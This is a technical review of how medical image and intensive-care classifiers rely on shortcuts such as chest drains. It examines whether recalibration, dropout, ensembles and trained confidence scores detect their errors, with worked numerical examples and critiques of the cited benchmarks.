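Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, corrected the model's output after ordinary training. They studied collapsed lungs, using CheXpert images in which 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. Their DenseNet separated diseased from healthy patients almost perfectly when the drain matched the diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.995. When it compared patients who had a collapsed lung and no drain with patients who had a drain and no collapsed lung, the AUROC was 0.23. This is far below chance, so the model usually gave the healthy patient the higher probability. (These AUROCs measure disease detection,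 not error detection.)

Kina and Petersen trace this to calibration. If 75% of patients with a drain have the disease and 25% of those without one do, a model that matches these frequencies must start from a much lower probability when it sees no drain. They therefore recalibrated the two groups separately, as if both had the same prevalence. To move a probability r from a group's prevalence π to a common prevalence π*, the formula is

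r* = (π*/π) r / [(π*/π) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) (1 − r)]

With π* = 0.5, a probability of 0.40 for a patient without a drain, where π = 0.25, becomes 0.67 after correction, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes". For a patient with a drain, where π = 0.75, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.33.

The correction brought both AUROCs to 0.73. Unlike ordinary recalibration, it can change an AUROC because it adjusts scores differently for patients with and without drains, which changes how the two groups rank against each other. The order within each group should stay the same, as long as higher scores still map to higher scores. The model gets no better at telling which of two patients without drains has a collapsed lung. The correction improves the comparison between patients with and without drains, so a single cutoff now works better for both groups. A separate, lower cutoff for patients without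 a drain would have much the same effect.

The correction could cause more false alarms in a real hospital than in the test. The test set had equal numbers of patients with and without disease in each drain group. In a real hospital, patients without a drain may well have a lower rate of collapsed lung, so the corrected probabilities would overstate their risk. The test set also had only 100 images, or about 25 for each combination of disease and drain status. Kina and Petersen did not measure whether the corrected confidence catches errors, although raising very low probabilities towards 0.5 should lead a screen to flag more of the missed patients.

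In the same test, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, two newer medical image models used with their weights unchanged, relied less on the drain than the DenseNet did. For MedSigLIP, correction raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.87 when the drain contradicted the diagnosis. But it lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.76 when the drain matched the diagnosis, so the correction seems to have gone too far.

### Getting by with fewer labels

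The correction requires information on whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen also tested a training method that requires this information only during training. The method penalises the model for giving different average scores to patients with and without drains who have the same diagnosis. With MedImageInsight, it reached AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.89 without later correction, the best overall balance in their study.

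A second model can supply missing drain labels. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector, designed by an AI coding agent, that found every drain in its test set and was right on 97.1% of the images. The researchers used it to label X-ray collections that had no drain labels, and acknowledge that it may have introduced errors. Kina and Petersen's detector was weaker, with an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images, so they kept only the X-rays where it gave very high or very low probabilities. That probably removed patients whose drains are hard to see.

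*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that detects both collapsed lungs and chest tubes. It first locates the lungs, then examines the areas most likely to show a collapse. The system performed about as well on patients with tubes as on those without, and it found real cases that had been missed in a large set of X-ray studies.

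Some methods don't use group labels in training. One of them, JTT ("just train twice"), trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the cases that were difficult the first time, assuming these include the patients for whom the shortcut fails. It did worse than Kina and Petersen's own methods in their tests, but they used drain labels to tune every method, so the comparison doesn't show how JTT would perform without them. *NeuronTune* (2025), which proposes another such method, describes improving the worst group's accuracy without group labels as challenging.

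A hospital could also keep the model and change only the confidence score. Sahoo and colleagues replaced the difference between the two highest raw scores with the highest raw score alone. On Waterbirds, with a target of answering 80% of cases, the share answered in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below average with the old score and 4 to 6 points below with the new one. The overall error rate rose by about 2 points. The same change can be a poor choice on other datasets. On NICO++, it raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for one of the three models there, adding random noise to the old score did at least as well.

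Checking whether any of these approaches worked still requires some labelled patients from the affected group. Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate only if the model has answered at least 25 of its cases. Effusions without a device make up 5% of the X-rays in the CheXpert-device training data, and the model answers 38% of them in the calculation at τ = 1. At those rates, a hospital would need more than 1,300 labelled X-rays to reach 25 answered cases. An estimate from 25 cases would still be rough, since each patient would change the measured accuracy by four percentage points.

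## Whether dropout, ensembles or trained scores do better

Most remedies for the chest-drain problem require someone to notice first that the model relies on the drain. A hospital that doesn't know which shortcuts its model uses could instead try an uncertainty score designed to separate wrong answers from right ones more reliably than the probability from a single run does. The main candidates are Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and scores that a network learns from data.

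### How the methods work

Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with dropout left on and averages the outputs. The score is usually the confidence or entropy of that average. Leibig and colleagues used 100 runs on retinal photographs, whereas Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) used 10 in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* and saw no notable improvement with more.

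To build an ensemble, developers train the same network design several times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights, and average the resulting networks' probabilities. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. Their outputs can differ more than those of dropout runs, because separate training produces a different solution for each network, while dropout only disturbs a single trained network.

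ConfidNet, the best-known trained score, is a small second network that uses the classifier's internal features for an image to predict the probability the classifier gave to the true diagnosis. Suppose the classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.95 and healthy 0.05, but the patient is healthy. The classifier's confidence is 0.95, but ConfidNet is trained to output 0.05 for that image. If ConfidNet learns which features accompany such mistakes, it can give a new patient a low score even when the classifier is confident. However, it can learn only from mistakes on labelled images, so it has little chance of recognising mistakes that happen only at another hospital.

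Other methods train the classifier to produce the score itself. Deep Gamblers adds an output for abstaining and uses the probability the classifier assigns to it as the uncertainty score. A method by DeVries and Taylor trains the classifier to output a confidence value with each answer. Both methods change the classifier, so they can also change how often it is wrong.

### Two benchmarks from 2022

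Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six medical image collections, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and retinal photographs. None of the scores consistently beat plain softmax confidence at detecting errors. They repeated the main comparison with two other network designs and got the same result. Plain confidence had an error-detection AUROC above 0.75 on every collection, but at a 20% false-alarm rate it still missed many errors on most of them.

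Ensembles of three networks improved accuracy, for example from 66.3% to 68.2% on microscope images of kidney cells, but they were not consistently better at detecting the remaining errors. TrustScore, which compares a new image with nearby training images in the network's feature space, did well on some datasets and badly on two where the network had not separated the classes clearly.

The tests mostly used new images from the same sources as the training data. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) added tests under distribution shift. Most of its images were everyday photographs, but it also used the Camelyon tissue collection, with shifted test images from a different hospital. Again, no score beat plain or dropout-averaged confidence across the range of shifts, except on images from classes the network had never seen.

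In a vision transformer (a newer type of image network), dropout lowered the AURC on tissue images from the familiar source from 0.009% to 0.005%, but raised it from 6.25% to 30.4% on those from the new hospital. A test at the original hospitals would therefore have favoured dropout. ConfidNet, tested with an older convolutional network, was a modest exception to the general result, lowering the AURC at the new hospital from 14.3% to 13.2%.

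Rounding can also make a good confidence score much worse at detecting errors. A very confident network gives many answers probabilities so close to 1 that a computer stores them all as exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an error-detection AUROC for plain confidence of 0.949 at 64-bit precision, 0.859 at 32-bit (the usual setting) and 0.693 at 16-bit. A hospital that receives only rounded percentages from its software would have the same problem.

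### Nine scores on four biomedical tasks

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, ran a similar test entirely on biomedical images. Their classifiers labeled chest X-rays, classified skin lesions and CT images of lung nodules as benign or malignant, and sorted fluorescence images of cells. The researchers tested each classifier on ordinary images, on images altered with blur, noise, distortion or brightness changes, and on images from new sites or batches or of unseen lesion types. They did not test ensembles.

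The table gives the AURC for five of the nine scores, as a percentage.

| Score | X-ray, no shift | X-ray, new source | Skin, no shift | Skin, unseen lesion types | Nodules, no shift | Nodules, unseen types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain confidence | 15.3 | 23.1 | 0.544 | 49.3 | 6.69 | 12.1 |
| Confidence averaged over dropout runs | 14.9 | 22.1 | 0.544 | 49.3 | 5.80 | 11.5 |
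| ConfidNet | 15.1 | 22.8 | 0.581 | 51.1 | 5.77 | 15.7 |
| Deep Gamblers' reserved share | 19.4 | 32.8 | 0.814 | 46.8 | 4.94 | 15.0 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 14.7 | 23.5 | 0.801 | 45.5 | 4.99 | 20.2 |

No score reliably prevented confident errors. Averaging confidence over dropout runs worked best overall, but the gains were small. On lung nodules, all three trained scores beat plain confidence when the nodules resembled the training data, but did worse on unseen types. This would be expected if a trained score learns which mistakes are common in the training data.

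The same kind of shift could also affect a method in opposite ways. DeVries and Taylor's method performed best on skin images from one clinic and poorly on images from another. Dropout helped with brightened chest X-rays and hurt with darkened ones. So a hospital can't assume that a method that worked after one equipment change will work after the next.

On skin images, the type of shift mattered far more than the choice of score. Images from new clinics raised the AURC for plain confidence from 0.544% to 0.799%, while unseen lesion types raised it to 49.3%. None of the nine scores got below 45.5% on the unseen types. Bungert and colleagues found that the unseen benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions in the training data. If a network has learned that rough, irregular lesions are malignant, running it many times with small changes probably won't alter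 its answer.

The skin results may not actually test dropout, though. Plain confidence, entropy and three versions with dropout have identical values in every skin column of the full results. With two possible answers, confidence and entropy must rank cases the same way. But dropout should change at least some rankings, as it did for the nodules, so it may have had no effect on the skin network.

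### Why AURC mixes accuracy with ranking

A jump from 0.544% to 49.3% looks like a collapse of the confidence score, but part of it must come from the classifier. AURC rises when the classifier makes more mistakes, even if the score ranks them just as well. With a random ranking it equals the overall error rate on average. With a perfect ranking and an error rate of r, then for a large test set

AURC = r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

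Suppose one classifier is wrong 10% of the time and has a useless score, so its AURC is 10%. Another is wrong 40% of the time, but its score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, which gives an AURC of 9.4%. Their AURCs are almost equal, yet a hospital could release 60% of the second classifier's answers without error, while no threshold would reliably get the first one's error rate below 10%.

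The same arithmetic limits the possible error rates on the skin images. An AURC of 0.544% means the classifier was wrong at most about 10% of the time. An AURC of 49.3% means it was wrong at least 18% of the time, if the errors were its most confident answers, and as much as 81% of the time, if they were its least confident. The classifier must have become less accurate, but AURC alone doesn't show how much its confidence ranking deteriorated.

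Bernhardt and colleagues avoid AURC and prefer the error-detection AUROC, because an ensemble usually makes fewer errors than a single network. This lowers its AURC even if its score is no better at finding those errors.

Jaeger and colleagues defend AURC because a method that changes the classifier can raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to catch. On CIFAR-100, for example, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than dropout-averaged confidence, but the dropout model was more accurate and had a lower AURC (6.7% against 7.3%), so it released fewer errors on average.

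The right measure depends on the decision. AURC is better for choosing between two complete systems, because the hospital cares about the errors each will release. If a hospital already has a model and wants to add a score, it should compare scores on the same set of answers, where either measure is fair. Comparing one model's AURC at two hospitals is the most likely to mislead, because both the accuracy and the ranking may differ.

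### Newer tests at new hospitals

Plain confidence was still hard to beat in 2026. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes from earlier evaluations that elaborate scores rarely detect errors better than confidence does. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ran a large new test in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the US, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether a finding was present.

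The researchers measured confidence as the distance between the network's raw score for a finding and the cutoff for reporting it. They compared this with two other measures, one based on whether the answer stayed the same when they slightly altered the image, and one based on how much of the network's saliency map fell on the chest. They did not test dropout or ensembles.

Distance from the cutoff was the best single score in five of the six combinations of network and site, but its AUROC for detecting errors among reported findings was only 0.646 to 0.685. Between 47% and 66% of the reported findings were false alarms. In Hanoi, the convolutional network reported 1,160 findings, about 657 of them wrongly. Reviewing the half closest to the cutoff would catch 63% of these errors and leave about 244, whereas reviewing a random half would catch 50%. The score was better at detecting missed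 disease, with an AUROC between 0.697 and 0.842.

Chapagai and colleagues also trained a simple model on NIH data to combine all three scores. Errors in that data were slightly more common when the maps focused more on the chest, so the model gave the maps a small negative weight. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, the relationship was reversed, and adding the maps lowered the AUROC by 0.023. Refitting the weights on Hanoi data made the maps' weight positive but brought no clear improvement.

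Cutoffs also transferred badly. At Stanford, the convolutional network still separated X-rays with and without oedema (fluid in the lungs) with an AUROC above 0.82. But with the cutoff chosen at the NIH, it found only 1 of Stanford's 121 cases (under 1%), compared with 42% of cases at the NIH. A hospital installing such a model would need to reset the cutoffs even if the model still ranked X-rays well.

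Recalibrating at the training hospital can make a fixed confidence threshold less safe elsewhere. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two convolutional networks on Stanford X-rays and applied temperature scaling with 202 Stanford images. The networks had been underconfident on those images, so the scaling raised their confidence. On X-rays from Boston, it also raised average confidence on wrong answers in all four combinations of network and disease, in one case from 0.721 to 0.764. The scaling can't have changed the ranking of the cases, but a threshold set in advance would have let more errors through.

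### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

An ensemble provides information that a single run can't, because its members can disagree. Its total entropy, calculated from the averaged probabilities, splits into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement

Disagreement, also called mutual information, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each member's probabilities and the ensemble average. It is zero when every member gives the same probabilities. The table shows three cases with five members and a yes-or-no diagnosis, with values in nats.

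| Members' probability of disease | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |
| Three at 0.98, two at 0.02 | 0.596 | 0.675 | 0.098 | 0.577 |
| Five at 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0 |

When the five members split three to two, each is nearly certain, but their average probability for the majority diagnosis is only 0.596. An ordinary threshold on the ensemble's confidence would therefore flag the case without a separate measure of disagreement. Looking at the split still helps explain the flag, because confident members that contradict each other suggest that they learned different rules, while five hesitant members suggest an ambiguous image.

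Researchers often call average member entropy "aleatoric" uncertainty, meaning ambiguity in the data, and disagreement "epistemic" uncertainty, meaning gaps in what the model has learned. If these labels are accurate, disagreement should be especially good at catching errors after a distribution shift. Jaeger and colleagues tested this with dropout runs in place of ensemble members and found no such advantage. On tissue images from the new hospital, a convolutional network's AURC (lower is better) was 16.4% when its predictions were ranked by disagreement and 15.1% when they were ranked by average entropy.

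An ensemble can expose a shortcut only if its members differ in how they use it. In the printed-marker example, if all five members learned to rely on the letter, the averaged prediction at the new hospital would still be about as confident when wrong as when right. If two members had instead learned to read the lungs, and were just as confident, the ensemble would split three to two on every patient whose lungs contradicted the letter.

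If each of an ensemble's five members had an independent 50% chance of learning the shortcut, all five would learn it in about 3% of ensembles. With a 90% chance, all five would learn it in 59%. But members share their training data and design, so they are unlikely to learn the shortcut independently, and the true figure could be higher.

### Coloured digits

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, argue that shortcuts determine whether a model's lack of knowledge appears as disagreement among candidate rules. They start from a dispute about what maximum uncertainty should mean. Suppose a model has to predict a coin toss without information about the coin's bias. It might assign equal probability to every possible bias. Or it might assign all its probability to two possibilities, that the coin always lands heads or that it always lands tails. Wimmer and colleagues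 think both states occur, and that shortcuts produce the second, in which each candidate rule gives a certain prediction but the rules conflict.

They tested this on handwritten digits, grouped into three classes, 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. They added a shortcut to the training images by colouring the whole image red, green or blue according to its class, or by colouring a single pixel in the corner. The colour appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They then trained ensembles of three small networks and showed them uncoloured zeros, a digit the networks had never seen.

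When at least 95% of the training images were fully coloured, the ensemble members were almost certain of their answers but usually chose different classes. Without a shortcut, the members were unsure about some zeros and disagreed about others. The coloured pixel had a weaker effect. When it appeared in every training image, the members began to agree again later in training. Ensembles of five gave broadly similar results.

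The shortcut also reduced accuracy on ordinary digits from 1 to 9 once the colour was removed. The ensemble got 97% right after training without a shortcut, 67% when 95% of the training images had been coloured, and 41% when all of them had. Guessing would give about 33%. Disagreement was generally lower on these digits than on the zeros, but it remained high for some images when the colour had been a perfect clue.

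This supports the claim that a strong shortcut can cause disagreement, but it doesn't show that disagreement would catch most of the resulting errors. The plots cover only the least confident 20% of predictions. At 41% accuracy, 59 of every 100 answers are wrong, so at least 39 of those errors are among the 80 answers not plotted. The plots don't show how much the members disagreed about those 80.

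The test also removed the shortcut, whereas hospitals will often see cases where the shortcut is present but misleading. Networks trained only on coloured digits haven't learned how to respond to a colourless image, so it makes sense that their answers scatter. A red 8 would be a harder test, because three networks that had all learned "red means 1 to 3" would probably give the same wrong answer with high confidence. A missing chest drain is more like the red 8 than the colourless zero, because the training data included many patients without drains, most of them healthy. All the networks in the ensemble could therefore have learned that no drain means no disease.

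Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that ensemble members may all adopt the same shortcut and therefore agree. They also note that ambiguous or contradictory data can make members disagree when there is no shortcut, so disagreement isn't proof of one.

### How often members share a shortcut

Few studies count how often the members of a medical ensemble make the same mistakes, but there are reasons to expect that they often do. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes networks that systematically rely on one feature when another predicts the answer equally well or better. It attributes this partly to how easily a network can extract each feature. A chest drain is probably easier to extract than a thin layer of fluid. If so, ensemble members that start from different random weights may all still rely on the drain.

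Researchers have tried to make ensemble members differ by training them to disagree on extra images. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) used synthetic images that recombined features that always occurred together in the training data. This turned several members away from the shortcut. In related experiments, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) counted how many members relied on each feature, and found that using more of the extra images turned only about 1% to 7% more of the members away from colour. Average accuracy was also lower when members disagreed more. These experiments used simple shapes and photographs of faces, so the percentages may not apply to X-rays.

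Mixing different network designs might also help. Zhang and colleagues used saliency maps to compare two networks' high-confidence predictions of a collapsed lung. The maps for DenseNet-121 highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of 18 correct predictions and all eight false alarms. The highlighted areas for ResNet-50 were more spread out, and it had four confident false alarms. DenseNet may have learned a location shortcut that ResNet used less. But there were very few cases, and saliency maps failed to reveal the shortcuts in the knee X-ray study.

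Disagreement among an ensemble's members isn't helpful if the members perform poorly, which may be why the five-seed ensemble did worse than a single model on chest X-ray questions.

### Near-zero entropy in brain-tumour outlines

Segmentation models outline a structure by giving each voxel, a three-dimensional pixel, a probability of belonging to it. In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether dropout reveals mistakes in the outlines of brain tumours on MRI. They ran two networks, the public model SegResNet and a UNet-Res they had trained themselves, 20 times on scans from each of 126 patients.

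They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their volumes, so 1 is a perfect match. The most important region was the enhancing tumour, the part that appears brighter after an injection of contrast agent. Doctors use it to judge whether treatment is working and to guide biopsies.

| | SegResNet | UNet-Res |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dice, whole tumour | 0.853 | 0.885 |
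| Dice, enhancing tumour | 0.918 | 0.714 |
| Mean entropy, enhancing tumour | 0.336 | 0.054 |
| Error-detection AUROC, voxels | 0.977 | 0.975 |

UNet-Res outlined the enhancing tumour much less accurately than SegResNet, but with far higher confidence. Its entropy stayed near zero even for patients with Dice scores below 0.6, so no entropy threshold would have separated them from patients with good outlines. SegResNet's entropy rose with the size of the error, and it also worked for choosing patients to review. The quarter of patients with the highest entropy had a median whole-tumour Dice of 0.835, compared with 0.925 for the quarter with the lowest.

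The AUROCs are nearly identical despite this difference because most of a brain scan is easy background. About 98.5% of voxels had a tumour probability below 0.05. Suppose the wrong voxels have higher entropy than the easiest 95% of correct ones, and entropy can't distinguish them from the remaining 5%. The AUROC is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. An uncertainty score can therefore match the reported AUROC while being no better than chance in the region where the surgeon needs it. The AUROC also measures how well the score ranks voxels within scans, but a hospital deciding which patients to review needs to rank patients.

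Wong and colleagues also report an expected calibration error of 0.915 for UNet-Res on the enhancing tumour, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. Their calibration curve shows that about 40% of voxels were tumour whatever probability the network gave, which would limit the error to about 0.6. Tumour voxels with probabilities below 0.1 could have pushed the figure up, because the calculation included them but left out healthy voxels in that range. But the error would reach 0.915 only if the network missed most of the tumour, which doesn't fit its Dice score of 0.714. The finding about entropy doesn't depend on this figure.

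The comparison between the networks isn't entirely fair, because the researchers trained UNet-Res with dropout but added it to SegResNet only after training. Switching off units in a network trained without dropout could raise its entropy everywhere, and SegResNet did show more uncertainty even on scans it outlined well. That might explain some of the gap in average entropy, but not why UNet-Res's entropy didn't rise with its errors.

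Ensembles have a better record on outlines than on diagnoses. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, compared many methods on five public collections of 3D scans, including test scans that differed from the training data. The most consistent was a simple method that calculates the Dice score between each pair of ensemble members' outlines and sends the scan for review if the average is low. Large areas of easy background don't inflate this average because the score compares whole outlines. The method would still miss an error that every member made in the same way.

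## Predicting 25 conditions in intensive care

In the brain-tumour study, the many easy background voxels made an uncertainty score look better than it was. Patients without a rare disease can do the same for a weak screen, because a model that answers "no" to nearly everyone is nearly always right. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested entropy screening on intensive care patients, using the MIMIC collections from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each case combined a chest X-ray with health records over time, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and a model had to predict whether the patient had each of 25 conditions. In the training set of 7,841 cases, the share with a given condition ranged from 6.3% to 45.5%.

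One model used only the health records and another used only the X-rays. The other three used both, including MedFuse, a 2022 design that combines the internal features of a records network and an X-ray network. All five are small by current standards. The test cases came from the same hospital as the training cases, so distribution shift can't explain the results.

Each condition has its own probability, so a screen can withhold the answer about stroke and release the one about pneumonia for the same patient. The researchers withheld the answers with the highest entropy and computed the AUROC on the rest. This AUROC measures disease detection, not error detection. They repeated this over the range of thresholds and took the area under the resulting curve, which they call selective AUROC. It is roughly the average AUROC over all levels of withholding, and they expected it to exceed the ordinary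 AUROC if the screen worked.

| Model | Input | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | Health records | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4% |
| ResNet-34 | X-rays | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4% |
| MeTra | Both | 0.707 | 0.661 | 2.3% |
| DrFuse | Both | 0.726 | 0.677 | 2.5% |
| MedFuse | Both | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1% |

Selective AUROC was lower than AUROC for every model. The paper says that combining the two sources substantially degrades selective prediction, but MedFuse had a higher selective AUROC than either single-source model, and its drop from AUROC to selective AUROC was smaller than that of the records model. Average calibration error did not predict the size of the drop, since the X-ray model had by far the worst calibration but the smallest drop.

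### Common conditions gain and rare ones lose

MedFuse's average combines ten conditions for which selective AUROC was higher than AUROC and 15 for which it was lower. Selective AUROC was higher for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of patients, and the 15 conditions for which it was lower were all rarer. The last two columns of the table give the calibration error separately for patients with and without the condition.

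| Condition | Share of patients | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Calibration error, all | With condition | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 45.5% | 0.718 | 0.755 | 3.4% | 12.1% | 4.0% |
| Respiratory failure | 28.4% | 0.817 | 0.872 | 2.1% | 25.4% | 7.2% |
| Shock | 18.0% | 0.820 | 0.748 | 1.7% | 38.1% | 7.1% |
| Diabetes with complications | 11.8% | 0.855 | 0.676 | 1.2% | 47.1% | 6.3% |
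| Conduction disorders of the heart | 10.8% | 0.824 | 0.826 | 2.3% | 41.6% | 4.4% |
| Heart attack | 8.6% | 0.713 | 0.633 | 0.8% | 86.9% | 8.1% |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke | 8.0% | 0.856 | 0.560 | 0.9% | 50.6% | 3.6% |

MedFuse recognised respiratory failure and shock about equally well when it answered every case, but screening raised the AUROC for respiratory failure, the more common condition, and lowered it for shock. The model's AUROC was highest for stroke out of all 25 conditions, but screening reduced it to near chance.

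### How a screen can withhold only correct answers

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition. The model gives 40 of those 100 a probability of 0.55 and everyone else, ill or well, 0.05. It finds 40 of the 100 cases and raises no false alarms. Entropy is 0.688 nats at 0.55 and 0.199 at 0.05, so a screen that rejects entropy above 0.6 withholds all 40 correct detections and nothing else.

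| | No screen | Entropy above 0.6 withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers released | 1,000 | 960 |
| Wrong answers released | 60 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| Sensitivity among answered cases | 40% | 0% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A clinician now reviews the 40 patients whose predictions were withheld, so they can still be diagnosed. But this review corrects no wrong answers, and the model still answers "no" with 0.95 confidence for the other 60 ill patients.

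The average calibration error before screening is only 3%. The model is badly underconfident about its 40 detections, but they make up only 4% of all answers, so they contribute 1.8 percentage points. The other 960 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and are right 93.75% of the time, which adds 1.2 points.

This pattern is likely when a condition is rare, because a model should start from how common the condition is. If 10% of patients have it, the evidence must multiply the odds by nine to raise the probability to 0.5. If 45% have it, the evidence must multiply the odds by only about 1.2. So for a rare condition, the patients with probabilities closest to 0.5, and therefore the highest entropy, are often those with the strongest signs of disease.

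### Calibration error by class

Class-specific calibration error uses the same formula as ordinary calibration error but includes only patients with the same true answer. In the example, it is 75% for ill patients and 5% for the rest. The ordinary calculation doesn't show this difference because it puts the 60 missed patients in the same bin as 900 correct answers.

For MedFuse, this error averaged 49.2% among patients with a condition and 8.9% among those without, compared with 2.1% overall. It was higher among patients with the condition for all 25 conditions. In all three models that used both sources, conditions with a higher error among the patients who had them tended to have a lower selective AUROC. Lechuga López and colleagues call the problem overconfidence in positive predictions, which is confusing because most of the error for the rare conditions comes from confident negative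 predictions for patients who have the disease.

However, even a perfectly calibrated model can have a very high class-specific error, which is the gap between its confidence and its accuracy within one class. If 100 patients each have a 10% risk of a condition and the model estimates that risk correctly, it predicts "no" for all of them with 90% confidence. About ten of them have the condition. The model's accuracy for those ten is 0%, so the class-specific error is 90%. For the other 90, its accuracy is 100% and the error is 10%.

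MedFuse's heart-attack figures look much like this. Its errors of 86.9% and 8.1% suggest that it gave patients with a heart attack an average probability of about 13% and other patients about 8%. The overall average would then be 8.5%, close to the roughly 9.3% of test patients who had a heart attack, a rate implied by the study's other scores. So the model's average estimate was nearly right, but the model could barely tell the two groups apart. To fix that, a hospital would need better evidence of heart attacks, which recalibration wouldn't supply.

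The paper's formula for this error groups patients by the model's answer, but its calculation groups them by the true answer. Grouping by the model's answer would be more useful to a doctor, who sees a confident "no" and wants to know how often such answers are wrong.

### The patients change with the threshold

Selective AUROC is computed on a different set of patients each time the threshold tightens. Suppose a model's probabilities are all exactly right. It gives 100 patients a 0.40 probability of being ill, 300 patients 0.10 and 600 patients 0.02, and the number who are ill in each group is 40, 30 and 12. The model answers "no" for every patient, so its errors are the ill patients.

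| | All answered | 100 withheld | 400 withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ill patients among those answered | 82 | 42 | 12 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Error rate among released answers | 8.2% | 4.7% | 2.0% |

Here the screen works well. Withholding the 100 most uncertain answers catches 40 of the 82 errors, compared with about eight if the hospital chose 100 at random. AUROC still falls, because the screen removes the patients who were easiest to rank, and those who remain have similar risks. In the earlier example, AUROC also fell to 0.50, but the screen caught no errors. A drop in selective AUROC therefore doesn't show whether a screen is letting errors through.

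Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, work out which cases a model should withhold to raise the AUROC of the rest. Withholding a case helps if the patient is ill but ranked low enough, or well but ranked high enough. The best range of predicted probabilities to withhold depends on how common the condition is and needn't be centred on 0.5. In the calibrated example, it falls among the patients at 0.10, but an entropy screen first withholds those at 0.40, where many ill patients are correctly ranked near the top.

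The single average also includes thresholds that few hospitals would use. Lechuga López and colleagues report that selective AUROC collapses at extreme thresholds, where the released cases become highly imbalanced. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) found that existing measures that average over thresholds fail basic requirements, and that the replacement measure it proposes substantially changed rankings on five of six datasets. A hospital with time to review 10% of answers would learn more from the results at 90% coverage than from the average.

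Much of MedFuse's drop probably comes from the change in patients. The losses were confined to the less common conditions, as expected if that were the cause, and average calibration error for those conditions was often around 1%. The link between class-specific error and selective AUROC is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it appears, since rarity affects both. But the published averages can't precisely separate the effect of miscalibration from that of the change in patients.

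A simulation could separate the effect of miscalibration from that of the change in patients. The researchers could keep MedFuse's probabilities and draw new outcomes from them, so that a patient with a stated risk of 10% is ill in about one simulated run in ten. The probabilities would then be correct by construction, and any drop in selective AUROC would come only from the change in patients. The difference between that drop and the real one would show how much miscalibration adds. It would also help to report the error rate among released answers, which selective AUROC doesn't measure.

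### Why temperature scaling changed nothing

Temperature scaling lowered MedFuse's average calibration error from 2.08% to 1.97% but left its selective AUROC at 0.705. Because temperature scaling preserves the ranking of yes-or-no answers, the screen withholds the same patients in the same order.

Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap between a real screen and a perfect one into several parts, including label noise, the model's limits and ranking errors. Rescaling confidence can't reduce the ranking errors. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) makes the same point about isotonic regression and histogram binning, two other common ways to recalibrate a confidence score.

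### Giving rare cases more weight

The researchers also trained MedFuse with extra weight on patients who had a rare condition. Suppose a patient's true risk is r and the training loss counts each ill patient w times. The average loss for a predicted probability q is then

−w r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q)

and it is smallest at

q = w r / (w r + 1 − r)

With a weight of 10, the calibrated example's probabilities of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.02 become 0.87, 0.53 and 0.17. The ranking of patients by risk doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.81 when the model answers for everyone. But the group at 0.53 now has the highest entropy. Withholding those 300 patients first raises AUROC to 0.84, whereas screening with the original model lowered it. However, the model now states a 53% risk for a patient whose risk is 10%.

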